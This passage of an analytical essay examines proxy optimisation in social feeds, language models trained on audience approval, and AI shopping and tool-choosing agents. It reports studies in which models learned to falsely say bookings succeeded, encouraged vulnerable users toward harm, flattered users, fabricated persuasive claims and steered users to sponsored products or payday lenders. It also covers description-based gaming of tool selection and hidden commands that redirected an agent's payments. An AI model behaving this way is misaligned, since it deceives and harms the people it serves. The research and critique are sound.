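Surveys may not detect the problem, because at the end of the month the woman prefers rants and will say so if the platform asks her. She is better off judged by her new tastes but worse off judged by her old ones. Choosing between these standards would require knowing whether she is glad her tastes changed, or would have agreed to the change beforehand.

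The example assumes that what people watch changes their tastes, and that their new tastes lead them to watch more. Simulations make similar assumptions. In one toy recommender, for instance, the user's wishes drifted only because El-Mhamdi and Hoang had programmed them to. Such models show that the incentive can exist, but not how strong it is on a real platform.

The nearest field evidence comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people who already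 used it had no comparable effect.

The accounts people followed help to explain this asymmetry. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who didn't switch. People kept following such accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so its influence continued. This may also be why earlier experiments that turned off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects.

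The evidence for drift in tastes is still indirect. Gauthier and colleagues measured attitudes and which accounts people followed, and found no significant effect on partisanship or on hostility between the parties. Their experiment also does not show that X's ranking gained engagement by changing people. The results for switching the algorithm on come from only 1,206 participants, who had chosen the chronological feed themselves and may differ from most users.

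### Field experiments with other rankings

Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 American presidential election. The first feed maximised predicted engagement, and the second was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts, and more to posts likely to start a constructive discussion.

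The engagement-based feed showed about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. People using it also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. The diversified feed showed less toxic content than the engagement-based feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. None of the feeds had much effect on how often people posted, liked or shared, so those measures would not have shown the difference. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and the experiment lasted only two months.

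*Bridging-based ranking* favours posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested it and several related methods on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, again around the 2024 election. A browser extension rearranged or replaced posts for 9,386 people, about 2,700 of whom kept the platforms' normal rankings as a control group. The others each got one of five alternatives:

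- posts that classifiers rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned moved up
- the same, with insults and outrage moved down
- posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value replaced other political posts
- posts that challenged stereotypes about the two parties replaced other political posts
- news from 95 credible outlets appeared in the feed

The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, averaged over all five. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the effect offsets about two and a half years of growth. On a broader index of polarisation, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations, which is tiny compared with how much people differ.

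Whether these rankings are better depends on the measure. They made users a little less hostile to one another, but users reported slightly worse experiences, so a platform that optimised for satisfaction might reject them. Users' well-being didn't measurably change. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so the effect on engagement was mixed.

Only the participants saw the altered feeds, so people writing posts had no reason to adapt to them. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would reward different posts. That seems plausible, but the ranking would also reward posts that the classifier wrongly rated as constructive. A publisher could use a document agent to reword an attack so that a language model rates it as fair to both parties, much as publishers already rewrite pages for search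 engines.

### Why platforms still need engagement data

The earlier version of the Twitter audit argues against abandoning engagement, because surveys are costly and few people answer them, whereas platforms have behavioural data on nearly everything they show. Suppose a single survey answer measures a post's value with an error variance of 1, and an estimate from engagement does so with a variance of 0.25. Matching the engagement estimate would take the average of four survey answers, and most new posts will never get that many.

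If the two kinds of error are independent, combining two survey answers with the engagement estimate reduces the variance to 0.17, lower than that of either alone. But, as with citation counts, more of the same data won't remove an error that many items share. If the engagement estimate overrates angry posts in general, more clicks won't correct the error, but a few thousand survey answers about angry posts would reveal it.

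A platform can therefore use engagement to sort individual posts and surveys to decide which kinds of engagement to trust. If people who write furious replies usually say they don't want more posts like the ones they replied to, the ranking should give replies less weight. Survey answers also contain errors, and a system that optimises hard for approval can exploit them, as language models trained on approval sometimes do. Platforms would also have to keep repeating the surveys, because the meaning of a reply can change once posters learn how much replies count.

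## Language models trained on audience approval

A recommender can only show people posts and listings that already exist. If no listing says that a watch case is silicone, a ranker can't promote that claim, even if it would increase sales. A language model trained to win approval writes the listing itself, so it can add the claim. Its training rewards whatever brings in purchases, votes, likes or thumbs-up, and discourages only what the audience notices and dislikes. Shoppers who can't check the material have no reason to rate the description lower.

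People often fail to penalise false claims. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants argued for true or false answers to survey questions, and the false claims were not significantly less persuasive than the true ones. The experiment was small, so it can't rule out a modest difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) studied 17 language models and 76,977 people in Britain. Extra training that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Models were more persuasive when they put more information into their answers, which also gave them more chances to be wrong.

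### Three simulated markets

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models worked from real texts, turning Amazon descriptions of electronics products into sales pitches, biographies of candidates for the US Congress into campaign statements, and news articles into social media posts. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source.

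1. The model writes two messages from the same source, with some reasoning before each.
2. Twenty simulated people read both messages, comment on them and choose one. GPT-4o mini plays these people from short biographies, such as that of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. The researchers train the model on the message that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning behind it, and discard the other.

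This method is called *rejection fine-tuning*. A second method, *text feedback*, also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou used 1,024 source texts per task for training and another 1,024 for testing. In the tests, each trained model competed against its untrained version.

Two equally good models would each win 50 percent of these contests. The table shows how many percentage points above 50 percent the trained models won.

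| Task | Qwen, rejection | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Elections | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Social media | 5.4 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The abstract reports a "6.3% increase in sales", but this figure means that shoppers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3 percent of the time.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The next table gives the percentage of messages that it flagged.

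| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation, elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism, elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation, social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
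| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts, social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The best-known result is that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6 percent. It went from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The increase is too large to be due to chance, although more than 95 percent of the posts still passed the check.

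The "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is a much weaker result. It amounts to about three extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two runs it flagged the same share before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other run.

Some pairs of figures in the abstract also come from different models or methods. The 6.3-point gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0 percent rise in misrepresentation paired with it comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 points with Qwen's rises of 22.3 percent in disinformation and 12.5 percent in populism. The abstract that El and Zou presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 has the same pairs. Matching the figures correctly doesn't always make the harm smaller, since Llama's own rise in election disinformation was 26.2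 percent. But it does make the supposed trade-off between approval and harm less consistent. Qwen had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation and gained almost no sales, while Llama gained approval on social media as its disinformation fell.

### What the checks counted

The disinformation check flags a message only if it contains numbers that are missing from the source. It would catch a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80, but miss an invented quotation without a number. The populism check flags phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which a truthful candidate might also use. People labelled 20 examples for each check and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of them for four of the checks, and on 16 for unsafe encouragement.

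The flagged falsehoods can't explain most of the gain in approval. Qwen's extra posts with invented numbers make up 3.13 percent of its posts. If the invented numbers raised those posts' share of the vote from half to all, they would add about 1.6 points to the win rate, but Qwen gained 7.5. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation accounts for less than 0.2 of the 5.9 points gained. The models mostly became more appealing in other ways, or through falsehoods that the checks didn't cover.

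El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests. Populism rose by an average of 19.3 percent and misrepresentation by an average of 18.0 percent, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7 percent. Disinformation on social media fell in three of the four combinations of model and method. El and Zou conclude that the effect depends on the harm and on how they describe the audience.

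Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The untrained Qwen model invented numbers in 1.66 percent of social media posts in the first experiment and 2.70 percent in the second, although it had not learned from either audience.

They also tested one of the trained models on real people. Participants compared sales pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after training with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, close to its result with the simulated shoppers. The significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, even though they came from 38 people and 49 pairs of pitches, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests.

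This test supports the claim that approval from simulated shoppers carries over to real ones. It doesn't show whether people prefer deceptive pitches, because at the rate in the table only about one of the 49 trained pitches would contain a misrepresentation. Nobody bought anything, so no one could return a case that turned out not to be silicone. The test also didn't cover elections or social media.

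### Learning from users' feedback

Earlier work had found more extreme behaviour in models that had no competitors. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

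In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs. Most rewarded good advice, but 2 percent rewarded encouragement to act on the wish, and their background details suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice, so its average behaviour would have looked fine. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

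Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing in safety data, which didn't help much even when it made up 75 percent of the training examples. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it began to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

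The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from a few exploitable users, but not how many real users are exploitable or how they would react over time.

Trials with real users have produced milder failures. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to attract "Love" reactions and tested each version on at least a million live prompts. The more weight they gave these reactions in training, the more the chatbot received. The most heavily optimised version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people are more likely to react with "Love" to a warm goodbye.

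### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

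Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The trial was a poor safeguard because users' approval had guided both the training and the trial, so users' preference for flattery would have affected both. A search team shouldn't evaluate its engine with the judge it used for tuning, for the same reason. The testers who were uneasy had applied a standard other than users' approval.

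This is good evidence that approval can mislead a company about a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up reward, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

### Competition or a missing signal

El and Zou blame market competition and warn of a "race to the bottom", but their experiment never varies the amount of competition. During training, the two competing messages both come from the same model, so a company with no rivals could do the same thing by testing two drafts of its own advertisement and keeping the more popular one. The experiment also has only one round of training, so no seller responds to a rival's exaggerations with bigger ones.

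A simpler explanation is that the reward left out truthfulness. The simulated shoppers saw two pitches but not the original product description, so they couldn't know which claims the model had made up. A related weakness of training on comparisons, noted in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), is that a choice shows which answer won but not why. If a lively pitch wins despite a false detail, training reinforces both the liveliness and the false detail.

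Newer experiments support this explanation because they produce similar harm without rivals. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. Each prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in that probability over three turns.

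When the juror's initial probability of convicting was 10 percent, the smaller prosecutor raised it by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. The larger prosecutor raised it by 37 points before training and 86 after. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The reward didn't distinguish logical argument from misrepresentation and false information, and all three were among the strategies most closely associated with a persuaded juror.

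Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misleading or coercive strategy that a prosecutor used. Suppose one prosecutor moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.9 with two of these types of strategy, and another moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.5 honestly. The first now receives 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the second receives 0.4. The penalty cut the use of these strategies by more than half, though it reduced coercion more than distortion. That may be partly because it counted each type of strategy only once, so six fabrications drew the same penalty as one. The same model set the penalties and measured the improvement, so some of the measured drop could also come from prosecutors using misleading or coercive wording that this model fails to flag.

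Teaching the prosecutors to recognise fabrications worked much less well. They became almost perfect at identifying false claims when asked, but used misleading and coercive strategies about as often as before. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) suggests that harm may not require training on approval. Across eight language models, an instruction to pursue profit made judgements about ambiguous safety documents more permissive.

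The evidence therefore favours the missing signal as the direct cause. Competition could still matter because it affects which reward a company chooses. Wei and colleagues' penalty made the prosecutors less persuasive than they would otherwise have become, and a company that accepts a less persuasive model may lose customers to one that doesn't. But OpenAI withdrew an update that its trial users had liked, so companies don't always keep whatever wins approval.

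An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying competition and the reward independently. In one condition, a single seller's model would learn from how likely shoppers are to buy after reading one pitch. In the other, two sellers' models would compete for the same shoppers and retrain after every round. Half of the models in each condition would also lose reward for claims that the product description doesn't support.

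| Condition | False claims if competition is the cause | False claims if the missing signal is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| One seller, approval only | Little change | Increase |
| Rival sellers, approval only | Increase | Increase |
| One seller, accuracy also counts | Little change | Little change |
| Rival sellers, accuracy also counts | Increase | Little change |

The models would need the same amount of training in every condition. A separate checker would have to count the false claims, because a model could score well by learning which ones the first checker misses. The causes could also interact. If false claims increased when a single seller was trained only on approval, and increased further when it had rivals, competition would be worsening a problem that approval training had already caused.

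## Markets in which AI agents do the choosing

Sellers now use language models to write for shoppers, and language models are starting to do some of the shopping too. A person who wants a toaster glances at a page of pictures and opens two or three listings. An AI agent receives the page as a screenshot or as text, with each product's title, price, rating, number of reviews, labels and position in the list. It can read and compare all of this, but it can't try the products.

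Agents choose software in much the same way. An agent that needs to send an email picks a tool by reading its name, description and *parameter schema* (the list of inputs the tool accepts), without seeing the code.

*Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) argues that delegation works best when people can state what they want, someone can check the result, and a mistake does little harm. Reordering printer paper meets these conditions, but planning a honeymoon doesn't.

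### How much of the agent attention economy exists

Yang and colleagues forecast an economy in which services compete for agents' calls instead of people's clicks. Directories for such an economy already exist. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) analysed listings for 367,174 tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to software. The listings include 169 tools named "send_email", so an agent sending an email could have many to choose from.

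Agents can also buy things, usually with a person's approval. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes Amazon's Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' shops when a customer asks. Tens of millions of products are eligible. Traffic from generative AI tools to American retail websites was almost eight times as high in the 2025 holiday season as a year earlier, though from a low base.

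Other parts of the agent economy are still mostly forecasts. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) had to simulate a market with agents on both sides, because companies were then designing agents to deal with people or with websites made for people. Advertising aimed at agents is also largely a prediction. Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect sponsored placements to lose value when no person sees the page, and think sellers will need signals agents can interpret, such as service guarantees. Some agent markets also offer less than their size suggests, since most agents in the ERC-8004 registries listed no service.

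### What shopping agents respond to

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displayed eight Amazon products in two rows of four, and asked an AI agent to choose one for a typical person. They made 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, shuffling the products, altering prices, ratings and review counts, and assigning labels such as "Sponsored" at random. Any consistent effect of a label was therefore due to the label, not the product's quality.

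They then fitted a model that gives each product an attractiveness U. The probability that the agent chooses product j is

exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)]

The table shows how each change affects a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time. The last two rows are calculations from the fitted coefficients.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
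|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

Some of these responses are sensible, because an endorsement or a high position may be evidence of quality in a real shop, and the agents had no evidence that the researchers had assigned both at random. The agents' column preferences are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude the two in the middle and Gemini the two on the right. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain list without images.

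The agents also sometimes missed simple differences. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical alternatives, GPT-4.1 chose a lower-rated one in about 15 percent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in about 29 percent.

These biases can change suddenly when a model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top row. A seller could lose customers after such an update even if no one had changed a listing.

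Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how much a sales line influences an AI agent's choice. They showed an agent two matched products, added a sales line to one, and raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time. Six lines seemed equally strong at equal prices, when the agent chose the product with the line in at least 95 percent of trials, but their value ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent of the price. One of the largest premiums came from wording alone. The agent would pay more for a product described as kept by nine out of ten buyers than for one described as returned by one out of ten. The main model was GPT-4o, so these values may differ for newer models.

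Tests on newer models suggest that product advice is still unreliable. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, a 2026 study, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on pairs of products with a customer's request. The model chose a product in 133 of 188 cases, and 84 of those choices (63 percent) were correct by the test's standard, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Without the request, the model always reported that it had too little information to choose. The study measured the quality of advice, so it doesn't show whether the position effects from 2025 persist.

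### First offers

In the mock shop, sellers couldn't talk to the agent. In the simulation by Bansal and colleagues, buyers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an offer. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers scored each purchase as

customer's gain = value of the order × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 if it misses any of them.

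When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. When agents had to search for themselves, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the total gain by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

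Agents accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. In the mildest case, however, agents accepted the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a 4.5-fold advantage. These figures also don't measure how much better the later offers were, and if all three were equally good, the customer would lose nothing by taking the first.

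An agent that takes the first acceptable offer misses any better one that arrives later, so businesses have a reason to invest in fast replies. Bansal and colleagues suggest that stopping early helps explain why longer lists led to worse purchases, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

### Choosing between tools

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two tools that did the same thing. They added a sentence to one tool's description saying that it was the "most effective function for this purpose" and that models should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used that tool correctly more than seven times as often as the other. Combining several edits to the description increased the ratio to more than eleven.

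The order of the tools also affected which one GPT-4.1 used. When both descriptions were identical, it correctly used the first tool in 80.2 percent of cases and the second in 13.6 percent.

The experiment did not harm users, because the tools were the same and the models completed the tasks about as often as before. Users would be harmed if the tool with the boastful description were worse. Boasting also helps less when rivals do it. Across ten models, the tool with added boasts beat the original by 81.8 to 7.3 percent, but it lost by 36.8 to 38.3 percent against a description that combined several kinds of edit.

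Li and colleagues ran related tests on five newer models in August and September 2026, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They changed one part of a tool's listing at a time and rotated the order of the tools. The models still tended to call a tool more often when its description explained the inputs, and when tools differed only in name, they often chose the first one listed.

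The largest effects came from the parameter schema, which developers write to explain how to call a tool, not to promote it. Renaming one field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut the tool's share against an otherwise identical competitor to between 1 and 10 percent, while renaming it "receiver" left the share at 35 to 51 percent. Avoiding the tool with "recipient_id" may have been reasonable, since that name suggests an account number and the requests contained email addresses.

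When a request required copying in another person and only one tool allowed it, all five models chose that tool, even if it came second. The biases therefore seem to matter most when several tools can do the job. Li and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or kept it to a minimum, so agents that reason for longer might choose differently.

### From a better description to a better reputation

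Small biases can matter more once sales affect later rankings. Suppose two sellers offer the same kettle at the same price. Each has 20 reviews averaging 4.5 stars, and their listings start in equally good positions. All the shoppers use agents built on GPT-4.1. One seller tunes her description to that model, and her share of sales rises from 50 to 60 percent.

The gain in the kettle example is realistic for a successful edit. In the mock shop, a single AI rewrite raised a product's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by an average of 5.6 percentage points. For a product that starts with an eighth of all sales, that improves its odds by about half, as in the example. But three quarters of the rewrites across the three models had no statistically significant effect.

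The agents buy 1,000 kettles in the first month, and one buyer in ten leaves a review. The tuned seller now has 80 reviews and her rival has 60. Both still average 4.5 stars because the kettles are the same. The shop then moves the better-selling listing up a row. With the coefficients that Allouah and colleagues estimated for GPT-4.1, the tuned listing's advantage in attractiveness is

0.405 (description) + 0.739 × ln(80/60) (reviews) + 1.045 (top row) = 1.66

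Her share of sales is 1/(1 + e^(−1.66)), or 84 percent.

| Month | Reviews of the tuned seller and her rival | Tuned seller's position | Tuned seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 and 20 | Same row | 60% |
| 2 | 80 and 60 | Row above | 84% |
| 3 | 164 and 76 | Row above | 88% |
| 3, if the rival copies her description | 164 and 76 | Row above | 83% |

By the third month, the rival gains little by copying the description. The agent first erred in reading the text, but that error has since affected the review counts and the ranking, which the agent treats as further evidence. All the reviews are honest and come from real buyers, so a search for fake ratings would find none.

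The example assumes that the shop ranks by sales and that the coefficients still apply with only two products. If the shop didn't change the order, the tuned seller's share in the second month would be 65 percent instead of 84.

Other experiments support parts of this chain. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents' choices became more concentrated when they saw the options sorted by popularity, with the number of recommendations for each. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced models' shopping accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 percent.

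### Are agents better buyers than people?

The hopeful argument is that agents don't get tired or act on impulse, so they can read every listing, compare products on what the user asked for, and ignore countdowns and flashing banners. Sellers should then gain less from gaming proxy measures and more from improving their goods.

Agents can be patient but aren't always. Most of those in the simulated market contacted few businesses. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of long shopping tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 searched more deeply than GPT-5.4 and asked the user questions later. Opus scored higher in all eight types of task, with 65 percent on product search, for example, compared with 52 percent for GPT-5.4. However, Opus finished only 84.6 percent of its tasks, while GPT-5.4 finished 99.4 percent. Opus may also have scored higher for reasons other than patience.

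Agents can improve on people even if they have some bias. In the herding experiment, most language models had little position bias, less than people had. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also chose about evenly among three identical businesses in Bansal and colleagues' search results. Position effects were strong in the mock shop, which shows that such results depend on the task, but the mock shop study had no human shoppers for comparison.

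The evidence on impulse buying is also mixed. In the mock shop, a label saying that few items remained didn't increase sales, and a "Sponsored" label reduced them. But when Buecheler and colleagues gave agents two otherwise identical products at the same price, the agents usually chose the one with a line about low stock. Resistance to deception varied even more. In the simulated market, fake awards, invented reviews and hidden commands had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hidden commands often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the business that used them.

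Even a perfect agent might not leave shoppers better off, because sellers would change their prices. In the model by Guo and colleagues, shoppers who compare products themselves can give too little weight to differences in quality, which limits what the seller of the best product can charge. An agent gives those differences their full weight, so that seller can raise its price. Whether shoppers gain overall depends on which products the platform sells and how much they differ.

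The pessimistic argument starts with the point that a million people may rely on the same agent, in which case they share its errors and those errors don't average out. The experiments support this argument for some biases but not others. All three models in the mock shop favoured the top row and the "Overall Pick" label, but their column preferences differed. In the tool experiment, the phrase "Developed by Google" made GPT-4.1 more likely to choose a tool but had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

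Sellers can also test their wording much faster on an agent than on people. Buecheler and colleagues used 1,152 trials to estimate the monetary value of one sales line, and a seller could run the same trials on the model her customers use without waiting for customers. Repeated testing would probably produce larger gains than the single rewrite in the mock shop. The seller's advantage could disappear when rivals do the same or the model changes.

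The argument's final premise is that no buyer would notice. This is plausible because a shopper who receives an adequate kettle never sees the better one her agent rejected, so she has little reason to complain or leave a bad review. She would notice a leaking kettle, however, so the market should still punish clear failures. These experiments can't show how many lesser failures people would notice, because nobody received or used the products.

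### Divided loyalty

An agent has *divided loyalty* if its provider earns money from what the agent recommends. The agents in the mock shop chose "Sponsored" products less often, which gave their users some protection against advertising. That protection may disappear when the advertiser pays the agent's provider.

Suppose an assistant ranks flights by their value to the traveller plus half the commission the assistant's provider earns. The first flight is worth $100 to the traveller after the fare and earns the provider $10. The second is worth $60 to her and earns the provider $100. The scores are 105 and 110, so the assistant recommends the second flight, and the traveller gains $40 less than she would have from the first. The assistant has optimised its relevance score correctly, but that score includes value to the provider.

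Providers already sell advertising. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google brought advertisements to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks. These facts don't show that the advertisements influenced the answers they appeared next to.

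Legislators have also scrutinised advertising in assistants, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). The paper cites an experiment in which disclosing an advertisement for a product users were looking for made them trust the assistant less. A provider that labels advertisements honestly can therefore lose trust that a competitor with less visible labels would keep.

Maier and colleagues told twelve models, ten of them open-weight, that they worked for a travel site with sponsorship agreements. The models then had to recommend either a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar unsponsored one for $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials on average, with a range of 17 to 81 percent across models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o averaged 53 percent. These results broadly confirm an earlier study by Wu and co-authors, in which most of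 23 models recommended the sponsored flight.

In another test, a user described financial distress, and the operator had instructed the model to promote payday lenders. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mentioned such a lender or loan in all 200 trials. Maier and colleagues counted mentions by keyword, so the count could include warnings against the loans, but a check of 30 answers suggested that this was rare.

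Asking the models to start with a neutral comparison table reduced sponsored flight recommendations to 1.0 percent for the open-weight models and to zero for the two from OpenAI. The models could evidently compare flights well enough when asked. But the user has to think to ask, and nobody may read the table if the purchase is fully delegated.

An assistant can also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) investigates this in a simulation. For example, if a sponsor's headphones cancel noise well but are uncomfortable, the assistant could ask how much noise bothers the user and never mention comfort. Its recommendation would fit the user's answers, so an audit of the final ranking might find no bias.

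The same paper describes two experiments by Salvi and co-authors with 2,012 people. Many more participants chose sponsored e-books when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books had ordinary placement in search results. But when participants could swap their book for a dollar, those who had talked to the chatbot were not significantly less likely to keep it. They may have liked the sponsored books just as much, or not known which other books they would have preferred.

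## Whether the failure can be avoided

A pessimist about proxies can argue from four premises:

1. Somewhere within reach, the proxy and the goal come apart.
2. The optimiser is strong enough to get there.
3. What it gains on the proxy there comes at the goal's expense.
4. Nobody corrects the proxy in time.

If all four premises hold, optimisation eventually does harm. Whether they hold depends on the market, and making one of them false is enough to avoid the harm. Each of the usual remedies targets one premise and has drawbacks.

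### Measuring more of the goal

A proxy need not diverge from the goal if the goal itself is easy to measure. For example, a marketplace can learn from the courier whether a parcel arrived, without asking anyone for a star rating. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, accept that in formal verification, where a computer proves that a program meets its specification, an evaluation can cover every quality that matters. They consider such complete coverage unrealistic for AI systems in general.

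People can also check results themselves, but this takes time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheaper, people's capacity to check it becomes the scarce resource. They say chatbots and image generators caught on early partly because users can judge the output in seconds. Stain-removal advice takes longer to judge, and a search engine can't test the advice on every page. Having AI check AI is cheaper, but they warn that the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks.

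A ranker can instead add more measures, but this may not protect the qualities it still leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a system that has to trade several qualities against one another but whose objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the system settles on a state that maximises its objective, every omitted quality is at its lowest possible value. If one of them were higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to improve a quality the objective includes.

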